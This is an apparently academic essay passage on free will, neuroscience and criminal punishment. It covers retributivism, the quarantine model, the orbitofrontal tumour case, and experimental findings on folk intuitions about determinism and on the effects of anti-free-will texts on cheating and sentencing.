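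In *Roper v Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that nobody should be executed for a crime committed before the age of eighteen. The defence had presented evidence that the brain's frontal areas keep developing into the early twenties. Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, observe that we already knew teenagers were more impulsive than adults and more easily influenced by friends. Since all behaviour depends on the brain, we could already expect some difference in their brains. The court also gave more weight to the psychological and common-sense evidence than to the neuroscience.

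Morse is right about causes and excuses, and Greene and Cohen agree with his account of the law. But his account describes the law's rules, so a sceptic about desert can accept it and still call the rules unjust. Kolber (2013) says in *The Neurolaw Revolution* that neither side has yet defended its position persuasively. To justify retribution, one has to show that rational people really deserve to suffer for their crimes.

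### Moore's defence and List's amendment

Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who amended the conditional account of "could have done otherwise", tries to show this in his book *Mechanical Choices* (2020). He separates four challenges from neuroscience. Three familiar ones are that our choices are determined, that they don't cause our actions, and that we are nothing more than heaps of cells. The fourth is that we know too little about our own minds to choose responsibly. Ray might believe he stole to pay his rent when he really wanted to impress his brother. But he knew he was taking other people's jewellery, and a court doesn't need him to know more about himself than that.

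Moore uses his conditional account to answer the challenge from determinism. He concludes that people like Ray, who would have stayed at home if they had wanted to badly enough, can truly deserve punishment.

List agrees that criminal law needs responsible agents but thinks this account is too weak to support basic desert. He would replace it with one based on agential possibilities, in which Ray really could have walked past the house. This seems to give Moore a firmer basis for retribution, but List rejects retribution anyway. He relies on a widely accepted principle that deliberately harming someone is justifiable only if it is necessary for something important enough. If making Ray return the jewellery, pay for the broken window and do community service would protect people as well as prison would, prison would harm him unnecessarily. Even when harm is necessary, as in self-defence, we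 regret it and don't think it good in itself.

Moore could answer that giving wrongdoers what they deserve is important enough. He has argued elsewhere that if you imagine having committed a terrible crime, you will probably feel that you ought to suffer for it. Many people have this reaction, at least to murder. But guilt also makes people want to confess and make amends, and it is hard to tell whether they would still want to suffer once they had done everything they could for the victims.

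List favours restorative justice, in which offenders acknowledge what they did, apologise and repair what they can. This may be hard for the offender, but hardship is not its purpose. List worries that talk of just deserts encourages harsh sentences, although retributivists can consistently support light ones. According to figures he consulted in 2022, the United States had 505 prisoners for every 100,000 people, compared with 67 in Germany and 57 in Norway. These countries differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to beliefs about desert.

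### The man with the tumour

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher with no known history of sexual interest in children. He began to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. The Hook's *Pedophile fix* reports that he was convicted, failed a treatment programme, and was in hospital with a headache the day before his sentencing. Doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to control impulses.

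Surgeons removed the tumour, and his urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme and went home. About a year later his headaches came back, and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and when surgeons removed it, his behaviour returned to normal. Pernu and Elzein say at one point that he was acquitted, but in their summary of the case they report a conviction. According to Petrie-Flom Center's *Law & Neuroscience* (2015), he avoided jail.

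Pernu and Elzein think the case is special because the tumour was the difference-making cause of what the teacher did. His behaviour changed when the tumour went, and again when it came back. But making a difference can't be enough to excuse someone. If Ray burgled the house only because a friend told him that the owners were on holiday, the tip made a difference too, and it doesn't excuse him. We also need to know how the tumour affected the teacher's ability to control himself.

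The evidence on whether the teacher could control himself is mixed. He admitted knowing that his actions were wrong, and he hid the pornography the second time, so he could still respond to the risk of getting caught. But in hospital he propositioned the nurses and didn't seem to care that he had wet himself. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which such behaviour followed brain damage or disease. Most of the patients had also done other impulsive things, so Joyal thinks the damage usually weakens general self-control rather than creating a new sexual interest. Burns told CBS News that the tumour might have released urges the teacher already had. If so, he could still have an excuse, because many people have urges they would never act on while their self-control was intact.

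Each approach to punishment directs us to different facts about him:

| Approach | What we should ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The M'Naghten rule | Did a disease keep him from knowing what he was doing, or that it was wrong? | No, so he is guilty |
| Morse | Was he able to reason properly about what to do? | Perhaps only partly, which might reduce his punishment |
| Fischer's reasons-responsiveness | Would he have stopped if he had had a strong enough reason? | Doubtful, since the prospect of prison didn't stop him |
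| Greene and Cohen | Which response would do the most good? | Surgery, and supervision until he is safe |
| Pereboom and Caruso | Is he still dangerous, and what is the mildest way to protect others? | Surgery and regular scans, with no detention once the danger has passed |

The neuroscientist David Eagleman draws a much broader conclusion from this case. In *The Brain on Trial*, he says that the drives we take for granted depend on the details of our neural machinery. Elsewhere, in a passage List quotes, he writes that criminals "should always be treated as incapable of having acted otherwise". But the case is a poor basis for that conclusion, because the surgeons gave the teacher back a degree of control that most people have all the time. His brain was computing both before and after the operation, so computation can't be what excused him.

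Courts can't always wait for a scan to settle whether a defendant could control himself, either. *When forensic psychiatry clashes with jurisdiction* describes a man who was already facing charges of threats and slander when a 2022 scan showed nothing wrong. A second scan in 2024 revealed an aggressive brain tumour. A court that tried him between the two scans would have had to judge his self-control from his behaviour.

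### Genes that make crime more likely

In *Original Sin* (2026), the behavioural geneticist Kathryn Paige Harden asks whether we should consider people's genes when we decide whether and how to punish them. In a hostile review, *Paige Harden's Original Sin and Free Will*, Morris (2026) says she argued in her previous book, *The Genetic Lottery*, that people are responsible for how their lives turn out only to the extent that *known* genetic and environmental causes don't explain it.

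If Morris describes that view correctly, it has an odd consequence. Suppose a new study links another gene to burglary, and Ray has the gene. He would become less responsible for a crime he committed years ago, although nothing about him or the crime had changed. Undiscovered causes affect people just as much as known ones do.

Morris says that Harden tries to hold people responsible without free will in *Original Sin*, and he thinks this brings back the theology she rejects. He argues that if all human behaviour has natural causes, moral responsibility either is compatible with that or does not exist. But this dilemma is less severe if there is more than one kind of responsibility. Caruso and Pereboom deny that anyone has basic desert but still hold people answerable for what they do. Harden could say that Ray must explain himself and make amends, and that his genes are a reason not to inflict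 suffering on him for its own sake.

### Quarantine without blame

Derk Pereboom proposed an alternative to retribution in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), and Gregg Caruso developed it in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021). They compare dangerous offenders to people with a dangerous infection:

1. People who catch a serious infectious disease are often not to blame for it.
2. The state may still isolate them, because people have a right to defend themselves and others against serious harm.
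3. So the right to restrain dangerous people does not depend on their deserving it.
4. The state may therefore restrain dangerous offenders, even if nobody deserves punishment in the basic sense.

The right of self-defence also limits what the state may do. If you can stop an attacker by shutting a door, you may not shoot them. Likewise, the state must use the least restrictive measure that will protect people. If an electronic tag would stop Ray from burgling houses, the state may not lock him up. If it must lock him up, it should treat him decently, help him become safe to release, and then release him. It also may not frame an innocent person to frighten others, because an innocent person poses no threat.

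Caruso also proposes a wider public health programme. He thinks that reducing poverty, homelessness, abuse and untreated mental illness would prevent more crime than prisons do, just as clean water prevents more cholera than quarantine does.

Humbach, a law professor at Pace University, also thinks society should treat coercion as a regrettable necessity and not as something offenders deserve. But his argument relies on a much more doubtful premise, that mental states almost certainly cause nothing. The quarantine model doesn't need this premise, so Pereboom and Caruso can accept that Ray's greed caused the burglary and still deny that he deserves to suffer for it.

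Caruso's latest book, *How to Live Well Without Free Will* (2026), extends his view beyond the courts to love, friendship and everyday choices. Carroll stresses that Caruso's case doesn't depend on determinism, since Caruso thinks we would lack free will in an indeterministic world too. Carroll also thinks Caruso wants to reject free will mainly because of what belief in it leads to, especially the idea that people deserve punishment.

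### Detention without an offence

Health officials can quarantine an infected person before he infects anybody. If danger is also what justifies detaining criminals, the state could apparently lock Ray up before he had burgled anyone. Current law gives him some protection. Morse (2016), in *Neuroscience and the Future of Personhood and Responsibility*, explains that the law leaves people free unless they responsibly commit a crime or are dangerous because something has impaired their rationality. A rational adult can therefore stay out of prison by obeying the law, however dangerous he may seem to others.

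Defenders of the quarantine model reply that we are too bad at predicting crime to detain people in advance. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 will commit a serious assault, and that a test flags 80 of them along with 10 per cent of the other 9,900 people. The police would have a list of 1,070 names, including 990 people who would not have committed a serious assault. Genetic tests don't solve this problem, because genes that make crime more likely don't make it certain.

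This is a good reply for now, but it would get weaker as tests improved. Pereboom accepts that detention without an offence could sometimes be right. He imagines a man who has been given, against his will, a drug that makes him almost certain to murder somebody within the week. There is no antidote, and nobody could watch him closely enough to stop him. Detaining him for that week does seem permissible. However, the drug has taken away his control, so Morse could agree. The harder case is a rational person who is very likely to kill but could still decide not to.

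Even then, sceptics have another reason to wait for an offence before detaining someone. People can plan their lives with much more confidence if they know they will stay free as long as they obey the law. Everyone benefits from this, whether or not anybody deserves to suffer.

### Losing proportion

Retributivists can say that a murderer deserves a longer sentence than a shoplifter. On the quarantine model, the length of detention depends on future danger. A shoplifter who will certainly steal again might stay locked up for life, while a woman who poisoned her husband for his money, and has no reason to kill again, might go free immediately.

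The reply about the shoplifter is convincing, because the right of self-defence depends on how serious the threat is, and nobody may imprison a person for decades to save a shop a few bars of chocolate. Detaining the poisoner is harder to justify. The state could hold her while it made sure that she was not dangerous, but that might take only a few months. Many people will feel that such a short detention does not take her husband's death seriously enough, and a sceptic has to say either that they are wrong or that some other aim, such as deterrence, justifies a longer sentence.

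The length of detention would also depend on medical luck. The teacher could go home because surgeons were able to remove his tumour. A man who was equally dangerous because of an inoperable tumour would have to stay in detention, although he was no more to blame. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* mentions a similar fear that brain evidence will lead ordinary courts to give longer sentences, because it makes offenders seem permanently dangerous. On the quarantine model, permanent danger would be a reason for longer detention, though a sceptic would insist on making that detention as pleasant as possible.

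### Would comfortable detention still deter?

In 2011 the philosopher Saul Smilansky argued that making detention pleasant would defeat its purpose. If Ray doesn't deserve any hardship, and we detain him for other people's benefit, Smilansky thinks we owe him compensation. Losing one's freedom is a great hardship, so the compensation would have to be large. Ray would end up in something like a luxury hotel that he couldn't leave, which Smilansky called "funishment". It would cost a great deal and deter hardly anyone. More people would commit crimes, and the state would have to detain more of them, which even sceptics would think a bad result.

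Here are some invented numbers. A thousand people have the chance to commit one burglary each. What it would be worth to them is spread evenly between £0 and £5,000, and they go ahead if that is more than the expected cost, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by how bad detention would be for them:

| Type of detention | How bad it is | Chance of being caught | Expected cost | Burglaries | People detained |
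|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh prison | £45,000 | 10% | £4,500 | 100 | 10 |
| Plain but decent | £30,000 | 10% | £3,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Luxurious | £5,000 | 10% | £500 | 900 | 90 |
| Plain but decent, with better policing | £30,000 | 15% | £4,500 | 100 | 15 |

Luxurious prisons make burglary nine times as common as harsh prisons do, and they put nine times as many people in detention. Smilansky's argument therefore has force if sceptics owe offenders full compensation.

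Pereboom and others argue that we owe people in quarantine decent rooms, good food and medical care, but that we don't have to make them as happy as they would have been at home. People in quarantine have a limited claim to compensation because they would endanger others if they were free. This seems right, and it moves us from the third row of the table to the second.

The second row still has four times as many burglaries as the first. In the last row, catching more burglars brings the number down again. Research on deterrence, including reviews by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, generally finds that the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. The table also exaggerates the problem, since most people who could get away with burglary refrain because they think it is wrong. Even so, catching more burglars is not always possible. In later work Pereboom allows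 limited penalties for deterrence, such as fines and short prison terms, which he also bases on the right of self-defence. These penalties make his model more practical but also more like ordinary punishment.

### Patients or people?

C. S. Lewis complained in 1949 that if we treat criminals as patients to cure, we put them in the same class as small children and domestic animals. A burglar sentenced to two years knows when he can leave, but one held for treatment stays until the doctors are satisfied. Morse, in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability*, similarly thinks mental states will remain central to blame as long as we see ourselves "as people and not simply as machines".

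The quarantine model doesn't imply that Ray is ill or unable to reason, so this objection is less serious for it than for a system that gave him drugs until he stopped wanting jewellery. Caruso and Pereboom think he is answerable for the burglary, so officials can ask him why he did it, tell him what it was like for the owners to come home to a ransacked house, and try to persuade him to live differently. Leaving him in a prison cell for two years without ever asking him anything shows less respect for his reason. Lewis's point about release is harder to answer. Sceptics could set a maximum length for each kind of detention, but they would then have to free some people who were still dangerous.

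### Dennett against Caruso

Daniel Dennett debated Caruso in their book *Just Deserts* (2021). Like Caruso, he rejected retribution and basic desert and thought American prisons were cruel. But Dennett wanted to keep punishment and to be able to say that offenders deserve it.

He mainly argues that a society needs laws its members respect, and that people will not respect laws if others can break them without penalty. Competent adults benefit from living under such laws, and they know the penalties in advance. If Ray breaks in anyway, he deserves his sentence in the same modest sense that a footballer who commits a foul deserves to concede a free kick.

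Caruso replied that Dennett could defend such a system without using the word "deserve". He thought the word was dangerous, because people who hear that criminals deserve punishment will take it in the retributive sense and support harsher treatment. He also challenged Dennett's view of luck. Dennett had once compared life to a marathon in which some runners start a few yards ahead. He argued that this advantage is unfair but hardly matters in such a long race, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Caruso answered that good or bad luck often leads to more of the same. A child from a poor and violent home is more likely to go to a bad school, get into trouble with the police and have difficulty finding work.

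Caruso is right about luck. If Ray grew up in a home like that, keeping the rules was much harder for him than for most people, and a fair system should take that into account. But Dennett's modest notion of desert deals better with two of the objections to quarantine. It protects Ray until he breaks a law, and it sets a limit on his sentence that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of what he will do next. That limit can be low, because Dennett has no reason to want Ray to serve two years if six months in a decent prison would do as much good.

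## Do people blame and punish less when behaviour is described as mechanical?

Caruso worries that talk of what people deserve makes punishment harsher, and Greene and Cohen predicted that neuroscience would weaken people's desire for retribution. Other writers fear that people who stop believing in free will might behave worse. Experiments can test these claims because they are about how people react. Researchers usually give people a short text that describes behaviour in mechanical terms, then record how they judge someone or how they behave.

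### Neurons or thoughts

Determinism and mechanism are different threats, and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias tested which of them ordinary people mind. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, asked students to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look and behave much like us. Scientists there have discovered what causes every decision. Some students read that brain processes completely cause the Ertans' decisions, and that genes and the physical environment completely cause those brain processes. Others read that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause the decisions, and that genes and upbringing completely cause those. The Ertans are equally determined in both stories, but the students reacted very differently:

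| What causes the Ertans' decisions | They act of their own free will | They deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brain processes | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

Nahmias concludes that most people don't mind determinism itself, but fear that if neurons cause everything a person does, the person's reasons have no effect. Malcolm argued that reasons would have no effect in that case.

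The groups were small, and the percentages leave out students who failed a check on whether they had accepted the story. About a third of those who read about brain processes failed it. Three-quarters of those who failed said the Ertans have free will, often because they thought brain chemistry couldn't explain everything people do. Counting them would raise the 18 per cent to more than a third, still far below 72 per cent. Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran repeated the comparison with more people in 2007 and found the same pattern.

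In *Experiments on causal exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo ran three experiments and found little sign that people without philosophical training think physical causes leave no room for mental ones. Kim had claimed that his exclusion argument relied on an ordinary, intuitive understanding of causation. Readers of the story about brain processes may simply have assumed that the Ertans' thoughts played no part, because the story never mentions them.

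Perfect prediction doesn't seem to trouble people much either. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a study in which people read a detailed account of brain-imaging technology that could predict every decision a person would make. Most of them didn't say that such a machine could not be built or that it would rule out free will, which suggests that they don't believe in a self that stands outside the brain.

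### Universe A

Other experiments suggest that people think determinism rules out responsibility, at least when they consider it in general terms. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided to have something else.

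Some students then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible. When Nichols and Knobe shortened Bill's story to one sentence, the figure fell to 50 per cent, still well above the roughly 14 per cent who said yes to the general question.

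Nichols and Knobe thought that anger at Bill might explain the difference. To test this, they asked people about two specific men, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes, each of whom had done the same thing many times before. In Universe A, 64 per cent said the rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said so of the tax cheat. In Universe B, most people thought both men could be fully responsible.

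Emotion can affect such judgments. In an experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, people who had just watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager judged unrelated cases of negligence more harshly. But emotion may not fully explain the judgments about Bill. Nahmias and his colleagues had told people about Jeremy, who robs a bank exactly as a supercomputer predicted before he was born. Although robbing a bank is much less upsetting than murdering a family, 83 per cent said that Jeremy was to blame. Nahmias's team also found no significant difference in how participants judged people in determined universes who did something bad, such as stealing a wallet, and those who did something good, such as returning one.

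Nahmias also objects to the wording. The students read that in Universe B a decision "does not have to happen the way it does", which could suggest that in Universe A people do what they do whatever the circumstances. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was like B, but they may not have thought that human choices alone were free of causes. Nahmias asked 99 other students to imagine the universe restarting again and again from exactly the same conditions. Forty-two thought a bolt of lightning would strike the same tree every time, and 36 thought a woman would steal the same necklace every time. Only nine thought the lightning would be the same but the human choices would not.

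### The bypassing hypothesis

*Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) argues that many people who deny responsibility in Universe A have misunderstood determinism. They think it means that our actions *bypass* our minds, so that we would do the same things whatever we thought, wanted or tried to do. We would all be like the child with the toy steering wheel. But determinism doesn't imply this, since Bill's desire to be with his secretary may be one of the causes of the fire.

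Murray and Nahmias tested for belief in "bypassing" by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". People who agreed with these statements also tended to deny free will and responsibility. Once the researchers controlled for belief in bypassing, the description of determinism people had read no longer predicted their views on free will and responsibility. We would expect this if the descriptions lead people to believe in bypassing, and that belief leads them to deny responsibility.

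However, the same figures could arise if the causation ran the other way. In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols suggest that people first conclude that nobody in Universe A has free will, and then express this by agreeing that decisions have no effect. They compare the problem to rain and wet roads, where you can predict either from the other but only the rain is a cause. When they analysed 60 people's answers, their order fitted the data well and Murray and Nahmias's did not. Sixty people is a small sample for deciding which judgement causes the other, and a third factor could have influenced both.

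Their next experiment is more revealing. They told people that earlier events completely cause everything in a universe, and gave each person one example: a decision about lunch, a sum or a falling tree. They asked whether the usual cause had no effect, and whether events of that kind happened there at all:

| Event in a determined universe | Average agreement that the usual cause has no effect (1 to 7) | People who said such events happen there |
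|---|---|---|
| Someone decides what to do | 4.75 | 53% |
| Someone adds two numbers | 3.50 | 88% |
| An earthquake knocks over a tree | 2.00 | 100% |

Nearly half of the people who read about a decision said that nobody in such a universe makes decisions. They were also more likely than the others to agree that what people think and want has no effect. Rose and Nichols infer that many people think of a decision as something that earlier events can't determine. The results come from only 95 of the 158 people who took part, because the rest failed at least one question about whether the universe was random or determined. If two in five people couldn't remember or understand the description, it is hard to be confident about what the others had in mind.

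Murray and Nahmias also told people explicitly that thoughts and wants do have effects in Universe A. People then attributed more freedom and responsibility to its inhabitants, as the bypassing hypothesis predicts. But the share who gave bypassing answers fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. Either the description of Universe A is very easy to misread, or many people can't believe that decisions could be determined and still have effects.

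### Why computers escape the intuition

Joshua Knobe asked people about a determined universe containing computers. People tended to disagree that the computers' programs and data have no effect on what the computers do, and they thought that emotions would still affect facial expressions. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025) adds that people think someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but not that they could crave it and resist.

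Knobe concludes that people understand the question and believe that determinism would destroy ordinary human agency, as well as responsibility, but would leave computers working normally. The philosopher Sam Murray disagrees in a reply to Knobe's article. In studies with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, he found that a fair number of people agreed both that someone would perform an act no matter what and that there was a slight chance the person would have chosen differently even with the same past and laws. Murray thinks people who give such answers don't have a concept of determinism unless they have taken a philosophy class.

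Knobe offers another explanation of the inconsistency in *Conflicting Intuitions*. He suggests that the same person often has strong intuitions on both sides. This fits a result from Nichols and Knobe, who showed 19 people that their answers about Universe A and about Bill could not both be right. Ten decided that nobody in Universe A is responsible, and nine decided that Bill is. Knobe may also be right about some people and Murray about others.

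Someone who accepts that a determined computer's stored data affect what it does, but says that Maria's beliefs would not affect what she does, is already assuming that Maria is not a computation. Their reaction therefore can't be independent evidence that a computation has no effective agency.

### How much weight intuitions can bear

Philosophers on both sides have claimed that common sense supports them. Experiments testing this have made it hard to maintain that nearly everyone finds determinism obviously incompatible with responsibility, but the opposite claim is no easier to defend. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, for example, reports that people treated determinism as incompatible with both free will and responsibility.

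Experiments can also show that some answers deserve less weight. If the bypassing hypothesis is right, people deny responsibility in Universe A because they take it to be a world where thoughts have no effect on actions, and compatibilists would also deny responsibility in such a world. If Bill's crime makes people so angry that they ignore what they know about Universe A, their blaming him gives compatibilists little support.

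But feelings may be part of how we properly judge responsibility. P. F. Strawson thought we should begin with resentment and gratitude, and Nichols and Knobe point out that people with certain emotional impairments make strange moral judgments. On that view, the calm answer about Universe A could be the unreliable one. Even if psychologists established how people normally judge responsibility, that method could still be wrong, just as people's normal way of estimating probabilities often leads them to false conclusions. A survey could therefore show that most people blame Bill, and why, without showing whether he deserves it.

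### Biological explanations in court

John Monterosso, Edward Royzman and Barry Schwartz (2005) asked students and suburban residents about people who had behaved badly. Some descriptions gave a physiological cause, such as a chemical imbalance in the brain, and others gave a cause in the person's experience, such as abusive parents. The researchers also varied how often people with the same cause behaved that way. Participants excused people more when the cause was physiological. In those cases they also more often called the behaviour "automatic" and less often thought that willpower or character was relevant.

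How regularly the cause led to the behaviour affected blame less than whether the cause was described as mechanical, which is hard to justify. Suppose two men are violent. One has a chemical imbalance that leads to violence in a fifth of the people who have it, and the other had a kind of childhood that leads to violence in nine-tenths. Although the second man seems to have had more difficulty avoiding violence, people may be more inclined to excuse the first because the cause of his violence sounds more mechanical. But the second man's childhood also had to affect his brain before it could affect what he did.

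Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery (2012) sent 181 US state judges a made-up case about a man convicted of a savage assault. All the judges read that the man was a psychopath, and some also read expert evidence about how genes and brain development contribute to psychopathy. Judges who read the biological evidence gave him an average of 12.8 years in prison, about 8 per cent less than the 13.9 years the others gave. Both averages were well above the roughly nine years the judges said they usually gave for such an assault. The diagnosis may have lengthened the sentence by making the man seem more dangerous, and this effect may have been larger than the reduction from the biological evidence making him seem less to blame.

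In these studies the biological explanation concerns one offender, who differs from other people. The computational account applies to everyone, so challenging free will in general is a better test of its effects. Azim Shariff and colleagues did this in 2014. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* describes their most striking result, in which people who had read a short neurobiological text rejecting free will recommended a sentence half as long as a control group did for a man who had beaten someone to death. Students also recommended shorter sentences after a term of introductory neuroscience than before it, whereas a term of geography made no difference. But students choose their own courses, so those who took neuroscience may have been readier to change their minds.

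Later experiments did not support this. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that changing people's general beliefs about free will had no effect on their moral judgments. Those judgments depended strongly on how much capacity to choose the particular offender seemed to have. Morse describes the law as also focusing on the particular defendant. Oliver Genschow and colleagues tested the effect of texts arguing against free will in a study of 87 professional judges. The texts weakened the judges' belief in free will but did not change the sentences they recommended.

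### Cheating after reading Crick

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that reading about determinism makes people cheat more. Some participants read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, from *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994) by the biologist Francis Crick. Others read a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. All 30 then did mental arithmetic on a computer, and the experimenters told them that a fault would make the answers appear unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the passage against free will let more of the answers appear.

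*Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* recounts another experiment, in which participants read a series of statements and then took a test. Some marked their own tests and paid themselves for each correct answer. Those who had read statements against free will paid themselves an improbably large amount. Roy Baumeister and colleagues soon reported that similar texts made people more aggressive and less helpful.

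Findings that weakening people's belief in free will changes their behaviour have been hard to repeat, though they led some scholars to conclude that scientists should be careful about telling the public that free will is an illusion. *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* mentions one failed attempt, from a large project to check published findings in psychology. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer and colleagues report five more attempts, with between 162 and 982 participants, which used the original methods or very similar ones and were largely unsuccessful. They often had difficulty changing people's belief in free will, so a weak text could be one reason that behaviour stayed the same.

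### How large the effects are

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combines the available evidence in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. It includes 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Including unpublished experiments matters because journals tend to publish striking results, which small experiments can produce by luck. The paper also uses two methods to estimate the average effect without this bias.

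The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. An effect of 0.29 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the text against free will would believe in free will less about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the text had no effect.

| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Average effect of the anti-free-will material | 95% confidence interval | Effect after correcting for bias |
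|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.09 to +0.24 | +0.06 or +0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | +0.33 | +0.11 to +0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | −0.12 to +0.91 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to +0.07 | 0 |

The effect on belief in free will remains, averaging 0.23 in the unpublished experiments alone. But it shrinks quickly, from 0.38 when researchers ask about free will straight away to 0.21 when they ask after another task.

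The effect on antisocial behaviour looks larger, but it comes mainly from small experiments, and large ones tend to show no effect. Counting only experiments in which the text clearly changed people's beliefs did not make the average effect larger. For cheating alone, those experiments did show a large effect, but three of the four results came from Vohs and Schooler's original paper.

The evidence on punishment is also too weak to support Greene and Cohen's prediction. The average effect is in the direction they expected, but the confidence interval includes zero. Genschow and colleagues warn that the corrected figures for cheating and punishment are uncertain because there are so few experiments, so the evidence doesn't show that the effect is zero either. Reading one passage by Crick, which most people probably forget within a week, is also a poor substitute for growing up with the brain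 films that Greene and Cohen imagined.

Even a reliable effect on behaviour would be hard to interpret, because the texts also change other beliefs. They weaken belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, about as much as they weaken belief in free will, and they slightly strengthen belief in fate. A later study, *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, found that belief in dualism was a better predictor of helping than belief in free will. Someone who stops believing in a soul but comes to think free will is compatible with determinism might therefore react quite differently from someone who decides that nothing they do matters.

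Such an effect also would not show that free will exists. Vohs and Schooler accepted that free will could be an illusion that makes people behave better. A finding that disbelief in free will increases cheating would be a reason to think about how to explain the science to the public, but not evidence against the science.

The texts change belief so little that any effect on conduct would be hard to detect. Suppose a fall of one standard deviation in belief in free will increased cheating by 0.3 standard deviations. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then increase cheating by about 0.09. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, an experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group, more than a hundred times as many as Vohs and Schooler had in their first experiment.
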